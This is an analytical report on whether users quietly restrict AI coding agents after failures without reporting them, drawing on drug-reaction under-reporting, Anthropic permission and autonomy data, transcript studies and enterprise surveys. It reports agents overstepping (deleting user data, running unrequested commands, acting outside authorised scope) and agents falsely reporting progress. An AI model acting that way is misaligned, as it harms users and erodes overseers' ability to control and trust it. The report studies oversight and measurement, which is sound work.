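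Severity made less difference than Hirschman's argument about safety would suggest. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%, so about 15 in 100 reactions were reported instead of 6 in 100. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At a single Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. This gap suggests that local arrangements matter a great deal, though the two studies also covered different reactions and countries.

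Clinicians' knowledge and beliefs explain much of the under-reporting of adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found under-reporting to be strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that 34% of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction.

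*Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* gives a more detailed list from 210 pharmacists in Ghana, who could each name more than one cause of under-reporting. The table matches their answers to the steps between a failure and a report. The last column is inferred, and nobody has measured how common those reasons are.

| Step | Causes the pharmacists named | Possible equivalent for an agent user |
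|---|---|---|
| Blame | Uncertainty about the cause (25.7%) | Unsure whether the agent, the settings or the request was at fault |
| Worth reporting | Not knowing that reports are needed (36.2%); little confidence in the system (31.4%) | Assumes that the vendor already knows or won't act |
| Know where | No forms available (65.7%); not knowing the procedure (49.5%) | Unsure whether to tell the vendor, the employer or a public database |
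| Accept cost | Workload (42.9%); fear of legal consequences (24.8%) or bad publicity (24.3%) | Has a deadline, or would have to admit to granting too much access |

The practical obstacles rank above the fears, which is encouraging because a vendor can supply a form more easily than it can remove a fear of blame. But the pharmacists were explaining why reactions go unreported *in general*, and people may find it easier to mention missing forms than their own reluctance. The list also leaves out failures at the first step, noticing the reaction, because people can't explain why they didn't report something they never noticed.

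The 94% figure can't be applied to agents, because the drug studies compared reports with an independent count of reactions, and no equivalent count of agent oversteps exists. Clinicians also report harm to others as part of their work, whereas an agent user is more like a patient reporting her own bad reaction. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) treats under-reporting by patients as a separate subject. An agent user has often lost no more than an afternoon, so she might be less likely to report than either a clinician or a patient.

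In other ways, failures are easier to trace with agents than with drugs. A drug company has no automatic record of what its product does inside a patient, but an agent's vendor may already have a record of the whole session, even if the user never reports the failure. Reporting could also take seconds if the product had a button for it.

The uncertainty about blame also differs from that in drug reporting. A pharmacist may not know whether the drug caused the rash. In the Kiro case, neither side disputed that the agent was involved, but they disagreed about whether to call the outage an AI failure. Users who blame themselves might report more cases if they could describe what the agent did and leave the question of fault for later.

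## What do usage logs and session transcripts reveal?

Usage logs and session transcripts exist whether or not anyone files a report, so they are an obvious place to look for silent de-scoping. The logs show that people give coding agents more freedom, on average, as they gain experience, but the published averages don't show how many people later took some of it back. The transcripts contain thousands of cases where an agent departed from what a developer wanted, but researchers have mostly counted only those where the developer objected in writing.

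### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, some from Claude Code and some from the company's public API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is cut off.)

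Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, and doesn't take the additional interruptions as a sign of less trust. People who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

The company also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. The table lists the five most common causes the company published. The last column is inferred.

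| Reason for interrupting | Share | Could an overstep be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Sometimes, since a correction may concern a wrong fact or a wrong folder |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Sometimes, if "excessive" includes work nobody requested |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | Probably not |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% | Possibly, if the user no longer trusts the agent with that step |
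| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |

No category is specific to unauthorised actions, and the five reasons cover only 68% of interruptions. An interruption stops one piece of work but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, so it is not a downgrade.

The rise in auto-approve has at least two possible explanations besides growing trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to set it up as they wanted. The rise could also reflect survivorship, if people who auto-approve are more likely to keep using the tool. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so only very committed users, averaging about five sessions a day, could have reached 750. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all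 20 reach 750 sessions but only 25 of the 80 do, the share using auto-approve rises from 20% to 44% (20 of 45) without anyone changing a setting.

The API data are much less useful for studying de-scoping because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. It therefore analysed 998,481 tool calls individually. About 80% seemed to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, but a single tool call cannot show whether the customer added that safeguard recently or had it from the start. Customers may also review an agent's work in their own software, where Anthropic can't see it. For example, a business whose agent emailed the wrong client could add a human check there without necessarily changing the API data.

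Claude also made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. When staff could check the classifications against internal data, Claude had sometimes labeled work as involving a human when it did not.

### How a rising average can hide retreat

A rise in auto-approve is compatible with many people abandoning it, because the average records only the difference between those who start and those who stop. Take 1,000 users, of whom 200 use auto-approve. Over the next month, 60 others start using it and 20 of the original 200 stop. (All of these numbers are illustrative.) The new total is

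200 + 60 − 20 = 240,

so the share rises from 20% to 24%. A chart would show steady growth, although one in ten of the original group has retreated.

The chart would look the same if 40 people had started using auto-approve and nobody had stopped, or if 140 had started and 100, half of the original group, had stopped. Distinguishing these cases requires data on individual users over time. Anthropic can link a person's requests across Claude Code sessions, so it could presumably count the people who stopped, but its study reports only the overall rates.

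Aggregate figures can also suggest de-scoping where there may be none. The 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Either change could shorten the longest turns without users having become warier.

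### Permission prompts and allow rules

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a second set of figures. Users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 3%, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier approval rate of 93%, though it is unclear whether that rate is comparable to the 97%.

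A 97% approval rate can include actions that users weren't happy with. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but people also approve dangerous ones. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline suggests that fatigue matters.

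Users seem to review plans more closely. But a rejected plan is a poor sign of trouble, because the "no" option lets the user ask for changes before any work begins. A developer might reject a plan to prevent an overstep, such as rewriting the whole project, or just because a function is badly named.

Rules that let an agent act without asking have become common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. 5% had allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python. A rule for Python has nearly the same effect as allowing any command, because a Python script can delete files or contact a server. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

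Some of this growth is probably because the product makes it easy to loosen the settings. When a user chooses "don't ask again" at a prompt, Claude Code saves an allow rule. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions also offer an option at many shell prompts to approve the command and switch to auto mode. No prompt suggests deleting a rule after an overstep, so a deleted rule is likely to reflect a more deliberate decision than a new one.

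New permission rules are easier to find in the logs than deleted ones. In the events that Anthropic's monitoring guide describes, a permission decision carries the label "user_permanent" when the user's choice creates a lasting allow rule. In an interactive session, later actions under that rule carry the label "config", as do actions that the current permission mode allows. If the user deletes the rule, the program starts asking again and the labels go back to showing individual choices. An analyst could infer the deletion from that pattern, but switching modes might produce a similar one.

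OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps a comparable record. In *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry*, Vaughan (2026) explains that Codex logs whether each approval came from the configuration or from the user. He suggests using the log to find commands that people approve repeatedly, then writing a more permissive rule for them. The same log could help someone look for changes that make the rules more restrictive, but people don't seem to collect it for that purpose.

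### Auto mode as the default

Before August 2026, users had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explained that by default every file write and shell command needed approval. A switch from auto mode back to manual approval was therefore at least a sign that the user had changed their mind.

On 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began starting in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. In an October update, Anthropic said the same change would reach most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. A user who now switches to manual approval may have had a bad experience with the agent, or may never have wanted auto mode and is restoring their earlier setting.

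An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users had chosen auto mode under the old default, and that 3% of them leave it each month after an overstep. That gives 9 downgrades a month, all following an overstep. The new default then puts 900 people in auto mode. In the first month, 90 switch back because they prefer to approve actions themselves, and 3% of the other 810 (about 24) leave after an overstep. Downgrades rise from 9 to 114, and the share that follow an overstep falls from 100% to 21%, even though the agent's behavior has not changed.

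The starting mode also differs between customers. Anthropic's documentation lists manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans and for people who use Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. When these users leave auto mode, they are still usually reversing a choice that they or an administrator made, so combining them with Pro users would mix two kinds of event.

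A mode change that the log records as a downgrade can give the agent more freedom to run some commands. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python command, so that the classifier can check those commands. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone with such a rule who moves from auto mode to manual approval may think they have tightened control, but Python commands will now run with neither a classifier check nor a prompt.

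Switching from bypassing all checks to auto mode adds a check on the agent's actions, but it would not change a chart of how many people use some form of auto-approve.

Returning to manual approval doesn't necessarily make the user safer either. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the 1,053-person study, far more than the testers refused. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepted that approving actions one by one leads to fatigue, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also said he was inspired to look for productive ways to run agents without access to harmful tools or data. An analyst could mistake that precaution for a reaction to an overstep.

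### Mode changes that users didn't choose

Claude Code returns to manual approval by itself if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Arantic's *Auto mode*, a third-party guide, describes this as a pause that ends when the user approves the action. A session might therefore go from auto mode to manual prompts and back within a minute, without the user deciding to restrict anything.

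An analyst could mistake the fallback for a user's downgrade in two ways. The log can list a denied auto mode check as the trigger for a mode change. If the fallback produces such an event, anyone who counts mode changes and ignores the trigger will make this mistake. But Anthropic's description of the event does not mention the fallback, so the fallback may not be logged as a mode change. In that case the log would show a sudden run of approvals by the user, and an analyst who inferred the mode from those approvals would make the same mistake.

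At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, according to Anthropic. A fallback requires at least three blocks, so fallbacks can have affected at most about a tenth of sessions there. They are worth keeping separate rather than discarding, because three blocks in a row may mean that the agent kept trying to exceed its authority, which would be more direct evidence of misalignment than a change of settings. They may also mean that the classifier was wrong three times.

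Other automatic changes have nothing to do with the agent's conduct. A session starts in manual mode if the user has picked a model that auto mode doesn't support, such as Haiku, or if the company has temporarily turned auto mode off. An administrator can also remove auto mode from a running session. Even deliberate key presses can be misread. In the command-line version, a user switching from auto mode to plan mode, in which the agent only researches and proposes changes, presses Shift+Tab three times and passes through manual mode on the way. If each press produces an event, the log will include a half-second downgrade to manual mode.

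Software updates can also change the counts. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some technical failures of the permission prompt as user rejections. It now records them as "config". A company that updated Claude Code might see rejections fall and wrongly conclude that its staff had become more trusting.

### Objections in session transcripts

Unlike the settings, transcripts can give some account of what the agent did and how the user reacted. Tang and colleagues, who define misalignment broadly enough to include faulty code, collected transcripts that developers had published alongside their projects. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as files, and the rest came from the first release of the SWE-chat dataset. The transcripts covered 1,639 code repositories.

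A language model read each session and identified possible episodes of misalignment, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed any episode that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896 candidates. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

Because the researchers counted only breakdowns that drew a visible objection, silent de-scoping is most likely to follow the cases they left out.

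The discarded candidates give some idea of what is missing. In about 15% of them, or roughly 2,060, the model had flagged the agent for an unrequested action but the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. The model had been instructed to ignore such cases, so this count includes only those it flagged anyway. Many of the developers may have been pleased with the extra work or not noticed it, while others may have undone it without saying anything. Tang and colleagues were right to exclude these cases from a study of visible breakdowns, but someone studying silent reactions would want to know what those developers did next.

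All 16,118 episodes contain an objection, but only 1,504 (9.33%) have a visible resolution. Some of the other 90.67% may also have been resolved, because people tend to complain when something is broken and move on when it works, so the transcript often ends or changes subject. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. In another 83 of these (5.52%), the developer mentioned taking over the work. The true number of takeovers must be higher, since developers seldom say that they are about to fix something by hand.

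The transcripts may be least complete for cases where the agent did more than it was asked, although the paper's evidence on this is mixed. Tang and colleagues argue that people are likely to object in words when an agent breaks a rule or does too much, but might silently fix a small coding error. They also found that developers took over most often after the agent had gone beyond the request, doing so in 13.33% of resolved episodes of that kind. They suggest this is because clicking "undo" is easier than describing in a prompt what to reverse. If so, many developers probably clicked "undo" without mentioning it, and their cases are missing from the dataset.

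Transcripts occasionally contain the restriction itself. One developer asked an agent to help set up passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the configuration that controlled the app's user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing user data, and a later change would have deleted the accounts again. The developer reverted the code and told the agent to stop implementing and only plan a recovery. This instruction sharply reduced the agent's scope, but the developer may not have changed any settings.

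### Persistence and trends

Tang and colleagues found that a session was more likely to contain misalignment if the previous session in the same repository did. The probability was 0.519 after a session with misalignment and 0.336 after one without. If developers restricted agents effectively after each failure, we would expect the opposite pattern.

This is weaker evidence against de-scoping than it seems, because some projects are simply harder than others and some developers complain more. Imagine that half of all repositories have visible misalignment in 60% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, with no session affecting the next. A session with misalignment probably belongs to the first group, so the chance that the following session also has it is

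(0.6² + 0.2²) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.50.

After a session without misalignment, it is

(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

These invented repositories nearly reproduce the published figures, even though nobody in them learns anything or changes any setting. The real data could reflect both such differences and some de-scoping. The real data also include only people who came back for another session, so they miss developers who gave up on the agent after a disaster.

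Malformed commands were the most persistent type of failure, occurring in consecutive misaligned sessions about four times as often as chance would predict. A cause such as an agent using the wrong kind of shell could explain this, since the errors would recur every day until somebody fixed it, and restricting the agent's permissions would not help.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of misalignment per user message fell. Agents may have improved, or developers may have given them safer tasks. Part of the decline may also have come from command-line sessions becoming more common later in the period, since they had 0.051 episodes per turn, compared with 0.132 in code editors.

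Broken constraints and false reports of progress made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while faulty code and unrequested extra work made up a shrinking share. Tang and colleagues found the same trends in both types of product, though not every change was statistically significant within each. Agents may have improved faster at coding than at following instructions. The trend could also mean that developers have learned to put their limits in writing, a form of de-scoping that would make violations easier to see, because an agent can only violate an explicit constraint if someone has set one.

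### Pushback and discarded code

The second release of SWE-chat adds a record of what happened to the agent's code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed Entire.io. This tool logs coding sessions and links them to commits, the saved changes in a project's history. The release is more than three times the size of the one Tang and colleagues used, so the two studies only partly overlap.

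In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. One user asked for an update to a README file, and the agent overstepped by starting to run installation commands instead. The user objected by interrupting and repeating the request word for word, but the example shows no sign that they restricted the agent afterwards.

The pushback rate of nearly half covers a very broad category. It includes corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work, and "correction" covers users who change their own minds, for example by deciding to skip the tests. A language model applied the labels, and it agreed with human labellers about whether there was any pushback on 79 of the 100 prompts that both had labelled. If the same error rate held throughout and all the errors ran in one direction, the true rate could be as low as about 25% or as high as about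 67%.

The definition of pushback makes an even larger difference. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per turn in command-line sessions, about a ninth of the pushback rate in SWE-chat, although many of the sessions came from the same source. One episode can contain several complaints, and Tang and colleagues filtered out anything they couldn't tie to a departure from the developer's instructions or intentions. Anyone comparing pushback with later downgrades will have to choose between these definitions, and the choice could easily determine the result.

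Comparing the code agents wrote with the code users committed can reveal rejections that users never stated. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of all the lines agents wrote ended up in a commit, a measure they call coding efficiency. Lines that the agent later rewrote count as waste in this measure. The code survival rate excludes those lines, and it shows that users kept 65.4% of the agents' final output. Most of the loss came from code that the user decided not to commit. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 of the deleted pieces had not reappeared in the commit in any form.

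Roughly a third of the agent's final output disappeared or changed before it was saved, whether or not the user complained. This is the closest measure of silent rejection in these datasets, but it is a poor measure of silent de-scoping. People also throw away code because it was an experiment or because they had a better idea, and a user can regularly delete an agent's work without ever reducing what the agent is allowed to do.

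Users kept more of the agent's work in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the committed code, but they may have just read less of it, so a higher survival rate doesn't prove greater satisfaction. Coding efficiency also rose from 44.3% in the first release of the dataset to 59.4% in the second. But the number of repositories more than tripled between releases, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to about 69%, so the increase may be due more to who joined the dataset than to the agents.

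The transcripts match the permission data in one respect, which is that users seem to watch most closely just before the agent starts to act. Tool calls that present a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but were the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. A user who has become wary might reject more plans without changing any permissions.

### Sessions that were never logged

The worst sessions may be missing from SWE-chat. Entire.io publishes a session's log along with a commit, so if the user abandons all of the agent's output, no log is published. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are.

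They estimate the possible effect in a footnote. A language model rated each recorded session from 0 to 100 for success, and the average was 73.2. Let *a* be the share of all sessions, recorded and unrecorded, that users abandoned, and give each of those a score of zero. The average for all sessions is then

(1 − *a*) × 73.2 + *a* × 0.

With *a* = 10%, this is 0.9 × 73.2 ≈ 65.9. It falls to 58.6 at 20% and 51.2 at 30%. These percentages are shares of all sessions, including the missing ones, so 10% means one missing session for every nine in the dataset.

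Scoring every abandoned session as zero is harsh, because some people leave after getting a useful answer or only wanted to try something out. If the abandoned tenth averaged 30 instead, the overall average would be 68.9. Nobody knows how many sessions are missing, so none of these numbers is an estimate of the true average, but they show that a fairly small group of missing sessions could change the result considerably.

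This bias is especially serious for studying silent de-scoping, because the more strongly a user reacts, the less likely the session is to appear in the dataset. Someone who corrects the agent and keeps the code will be included, while someone who deletes all the code and does the job by hand may not be.

### Which restrictions each source can detect

The table compares the forms of de-scoping with the three kinds of record. The entries for settings assume that the log tracks individual users over time, which the published averages do not do.

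| Form | Settings and permission logs | Transcripts | Committed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter written instructions | No, since prompt text is left out by default | Yes, when the user types them in the session | No |
| Closer checking | No | Only if the user then objects | Perhaps, as more deleted code |
| Approval of each action | Yes, if automatic changes are excluded | Rarely, unless the user mentions it | No |
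| Removed tools or data | Partly, though a disconnected tool may just have failed | Partly, when calls to a tool stop | No |
| Withheld task types | Only as a change in activity | If the user says so, or as missing requests over many sessions | Perhaps, as more code written by hand |
| Abandonment | Only as inactivity | Only as an absence of sessions | No, and the last session may be missing |

The first and third rows suggest why the sources would be more useful together. A settings log can record when a user left auto mode, and a transcript can show that the agent had deleted the wrong folder ten minutes earlier. Anthropic can study Claude Code workflows from start to finish, so it may be able to connect the two. An employer could do something similar for its own staff, because the detailed logs in the monitoring guide go to a collector that the customer chooses. Anthropic treats its own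 operational telemetry as a separate stream.

Even a perfect match between the settings log and the transcript would not show that the user hadn't reported the failure. A developer might leave auto mode at 3:10 and email the vendor at 3:15, and neither record would contain the email.

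## What can company surveys and support tickets show?

Logs don't show whether a user told anyone about a failure, but researchers can ask in a survey. The large company surveys of 2026 suggest that many organisations have seen an AI agent misbehave. However, their published results don't link failures to both restrictions and reports, so they reveal little about silent de-scoping. Support tickets might reveal more, but mainly to the vendors who hold them.

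### Incident rates from 31% to 99%

Three surveys asked senior people about trouble with agents and got very different answers. The Harris Poll ran the first for Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 31% of chief information officers (CIOs) had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers. In the UK, 53% had.

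The second comes from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm. According to TechInformed, 65% of EMA's respondents reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. EMA did the work for Cequence Security, a security vendor whose *New Cequence & EMA Research* presents the results next to a description of its product for controlling agents.

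The accounting and consulting firm EY ran the third survey with Oxford Economics, and 99% of respondents reported an incident or near miss, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

| Survey | What counted | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris Poll for Dataiku | A breach of company policy that affected the business or customers | 31% | 685 CIOs in eight countries |
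| EMA for Cequence | An action outside the agent's intended scope or authorised access, including near misses | 65% | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with 1,000 or more employees |
| EY and Oxford Economics | Any agent problem or near miss that needed intervention or remediation | 99% | 1,754 senior business and government leaders |

Near misses explain much of the spread. EMA's 65% combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact on their organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss. Without the near misses, EMA's figure is close to Dataiku's and fairly close to EY's. EY surveyed 202 AI decision-makers at large US public companies, and 36% of those piloting or deploying agents had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). The three survey questions covered different things, so the agreement may be partly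 luck, but "about a third have noticed real harm" is probably a better summary than any of the headlines.

EY's 99% figure uses a much lower threshold. An incident in which an employee stopped an agent from sending one wrong invoice would count, and EY did not assess severity. Many of these incidents probably did no damage. Among organisations that had seen an incorrect agent action, 77% of those with EY's recommended set of controls said they had prevented every such action from taking effect, as did 62% of those without it.

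About 99% of EY's 1,754 respondents had an incident. The roughly 18 who didn't are too few to show whether companies that have incidents restrict their agents more than companies that don't. EY (2025) also got 99% a year earlier, when it asked 975 executives about financial losses from AI-related risks.

### Exposure, knowledge and blame

All three surveys counted organisations with *at least one* incident, and that share rises with the number of agents and the length of time. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of an incident in any month, independently of the others. A company with one agent then has a chance of

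1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

of at least one incident in a year. With ten agents, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%. (The 1% is invented.) The agents are equally well behaved in both companies. EY asked about the previous 12 months, while the reported EMA figures have no stated time limit, so the two would differ even if the definitions matched.

The answers also depend on what the respondent knows. In the EMA survey, 47% had no automated, central inventory of their organisation's agents, and 46% could not easily and completely produce a record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. Yet only 1% said they were unsure whether an agent had acted out of scope. Some of the third who reported no such action must simply not have heard of one. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that at seven of the 202 organisations, the first word of such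 behaviour most often came from a customer or partner.

CIOs may have a personal reason to keep the number down. In a survey by the communications company 8x8, 52% of technology leaders held the CIO accountable for agents' errors, even when somebody else had control (Kervin, 2026, *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*). This might help explain why Dataiku's figure is the lowest, although its narrow definition would explain that on its own.

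The UK figure of 53% may come from a small sample. Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* describes an earlier Harris Poll with 600 interviews, 75 of them in the UK. If the later survey had a similar number of UK interviews, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The UK rate would probably still be higher than the global one, but it might not be more than half.

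The sponsors' interests are mostly opposed to the CIOs'. Cequence sells agent security and EY sells advice on governance, so both benefit if companies worry about their agents. That doesn't make the numbers false, but it may affect which questions the researchers ask and whether the headline includes near misses. A sponsor that wants to sell autonomy might choose different wording. Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, reports that 98% of enterprise leaders surveyed by Caylent, a cloud consultancy, would let agents change live systems on their own "provided the right safeguards are in place". With that condition in the question, it is hard to see why anyone would say no.

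### Did companies retreat between July and August?

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked a question much closer to de-scoping. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the results for organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% either let agents make certain changes to live systems with automated tests but no human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July.

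The total fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, but it combines companies that already allowed unreviewed changes with those building towards them. In August, these groups were 32% and 24%. The article gives no such split for July, so we can't tell from the totals whether companies restricted their agents. If 32% already allowed unreviewed changes in July, then only plans fell, from 43% to 24%, and no company need have restricted an agent. If plans stood at 24% in both months, the share allowing unreviewed changes fell from 51% to 32%, which would be a large retreat.

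The two waves also had different respondents, each a self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group, but this can't explain the fall. They were more permissive than average in July, at 88%, so their larger share in August should have raised the total slightly, to about 77%, if nothing else had changed. But their figure also fell, to 61%.

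Other differences between the groups could still matter. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so the August group may have included more companies that already used them. July may also have been unusual. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* gives the June figure as 66% of 157 respondents, which would make the series 66% in June, 75% in July and 56% in August. If the June figure included organisations with no autonomous agents, the comparable August figure is 47%.

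Among organisations deploying agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future is a clearer sign of caution. It rose from 20% to 42%, an increase that VentureBeat found statistically significant. A company that was bringing people back to check its agents' work would presumably have to pay for them, but spending plans hardly changed. In July, 31% expected human review to be the area of reliability spending that grew most, compared with 30% in August.

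Even if companies really did pull back, failures might not be the reason. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment said that, within the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of a customer. Plumb doesn't report whether these were the companies that kept human approval. The July survey is evidence against failures leading to more human oversight, since VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that companies harmed by a bad evaluation were the most likely to remove humans from the loop.

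That finding resembles the result from Mittal and colleagues, whose participants were more willing to delegate again if they had experienced a failure. Companies may respond to a failure with better automated tests instead of human review, but it could equally be that companies with less human review have more failures because nobody catches them. To distinguish these explanations, VentureBeat would need to ask companies when the failure happened and when they changed their rules.

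I think the evidence shows only that companies reading VentureBeat probably became less keen on unreviewed changes over the summer. Nobody has shown that they restricted agents already in use.

### Restrictions without a failure

Surveys record many restrictions, but usually for reasons other than an agent overstepping. EMA asked respondents what had happened to most of their organisation's agent pilots that didn't reach production. 19% said their organisation had paused them indefinitely, and 12% said it had formally discontinued or abandoned them. Mascellino describes this as about 30% of all pilots, but according to TechInformed's wording of the question, the percentages count organisations, not pilots. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of stalls, but a security team can have concerns about an agent that has never done anything wrong.

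Permission records can also miss de-scoping when a company abandons a pilot. According to Cequence Security, many of the agents in abandoned pilots had real access to company systems, and nobody removed their credentials afterwards. Their permissions stayed the same even though the companies had stopped giving them any work, which is the strongest form of de-scoping.

In an earlier Harris Poll of more than 800 senior data executives, Dataiku found that 52% had delayed or blocked an agent's deployment because they couldn't explain how it reached its results. Neely reports that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. These companies restricted agents before the agents could overstep in real use.

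### Questions that would measure silent de-scoping

A better survey would go to the people who use agents. A CIO is unlikely to know that one developer turned off auto-approve on a Tuesday. It would also show respondents concrete scenarios, since people remember few failures when asked without a prompt. A short version could have five questions:

1. In the past three months, did you do any of the following with an AI agent: write stricter instructions, check its work more closely, require approval for more actions, remove a tool or data, stop giving it a type of task, or stop using it? Did you give it more freedom in any of these ways?
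2. In the same period, did an agent do any of these things: change files or records outside the task, send or publish something without asking, delete something you wanted to keep, or tell you it had finished work it hadn't done? (Yes, no or not sure for each.)
3. Think of the most recent case. Did it happen before or after the change you described, and by roughly how long?
4. What was the main reason for the change: something the agent did, poor results, cost, company policy, privacy, something you read, or another reason?
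5. Whom did you tell about the agent's behaviour: the vendor, your employer, a public database, an online forum, a colleague or nobody?

Everyone should answer the first two questions, including people who haven't changed anything. Testing the hypothesis means comparing users who restricted an agent with users who didn't, and a survey limited to people with a failure to describe would leave out the second group. Asking about changes first also makes respondents less likely to search for a restriction to match the alarming story they have just read.

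The fifth question needs a separate answer for each place a user might report a failure, because reports to different places have different effects. Someone who complained informally to a colleague still counts as silent under the definition used here, but someone who told her manager does not, even if the vendor never heard about it. The researchers should also recruit former users, or they will miss the people who reacted most strongly.

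This survey would still depend on users noticing the failure and remembering what happened. A three-month period is a compromise, since a shorter one would produce fewer cases and a longer one would make the order of events harder to remember.

### What a support ticket might contain

Customers sometimes file support tickets because they need help restricting an agent or repairing damage it caused. How much customers reveal probably depends on what they are asking for. The last column of the table is inferred.

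| Request | What support staff need to know | What the ticket probably reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Restore files | Which files, and when they disappeared | The damage and the time, but perhaps not the cause |
| Refund usage | Why the charge was unfair | The failure, possibly exaggerated |
| Disable a connector, which links the agent to a service such as email | Which connector and which account | Little or nothing about a failure |
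| Cancel a subscription | Which account | A reason picked from a menu, if any |

Customers who ask support how to change a setting often don't mention the agent's failure because they have already decided what to do about it. They only need to find the setting, and describing what the agent did wouldn't help with that. In a company, the person writing may be an administrator who was told only to "turn off the email thing".

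Some customers ask support to restrict an agent without reporting what it did, so they still count as silent. They are easier to find than most silent customers because the vendor has a dated request in their own words. But few customers need to ask, since most can change the setting themselves. In an invented example, 1,000 customers restrict an agent after it oversteps. 950 change the setting themselves, 40 ask support to change it without giving a reason, and 10 describe what happened. Searching the tickets for agent failures would find only the last 10. Searching for requests to restrict an agent would find all 50 who contacted support, along with every customer who wanted the same change for some other reason.

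Refund requests, by contrast, may overstate how often agents are at fault, because customers who want their money back have a reason to describe the failure in detail and blame the agent. Cancellation menus can hide a failure even when customers answer truthfully. For example, someone who stopped using an agent after it emptied a folder might choose "I no longer need this".

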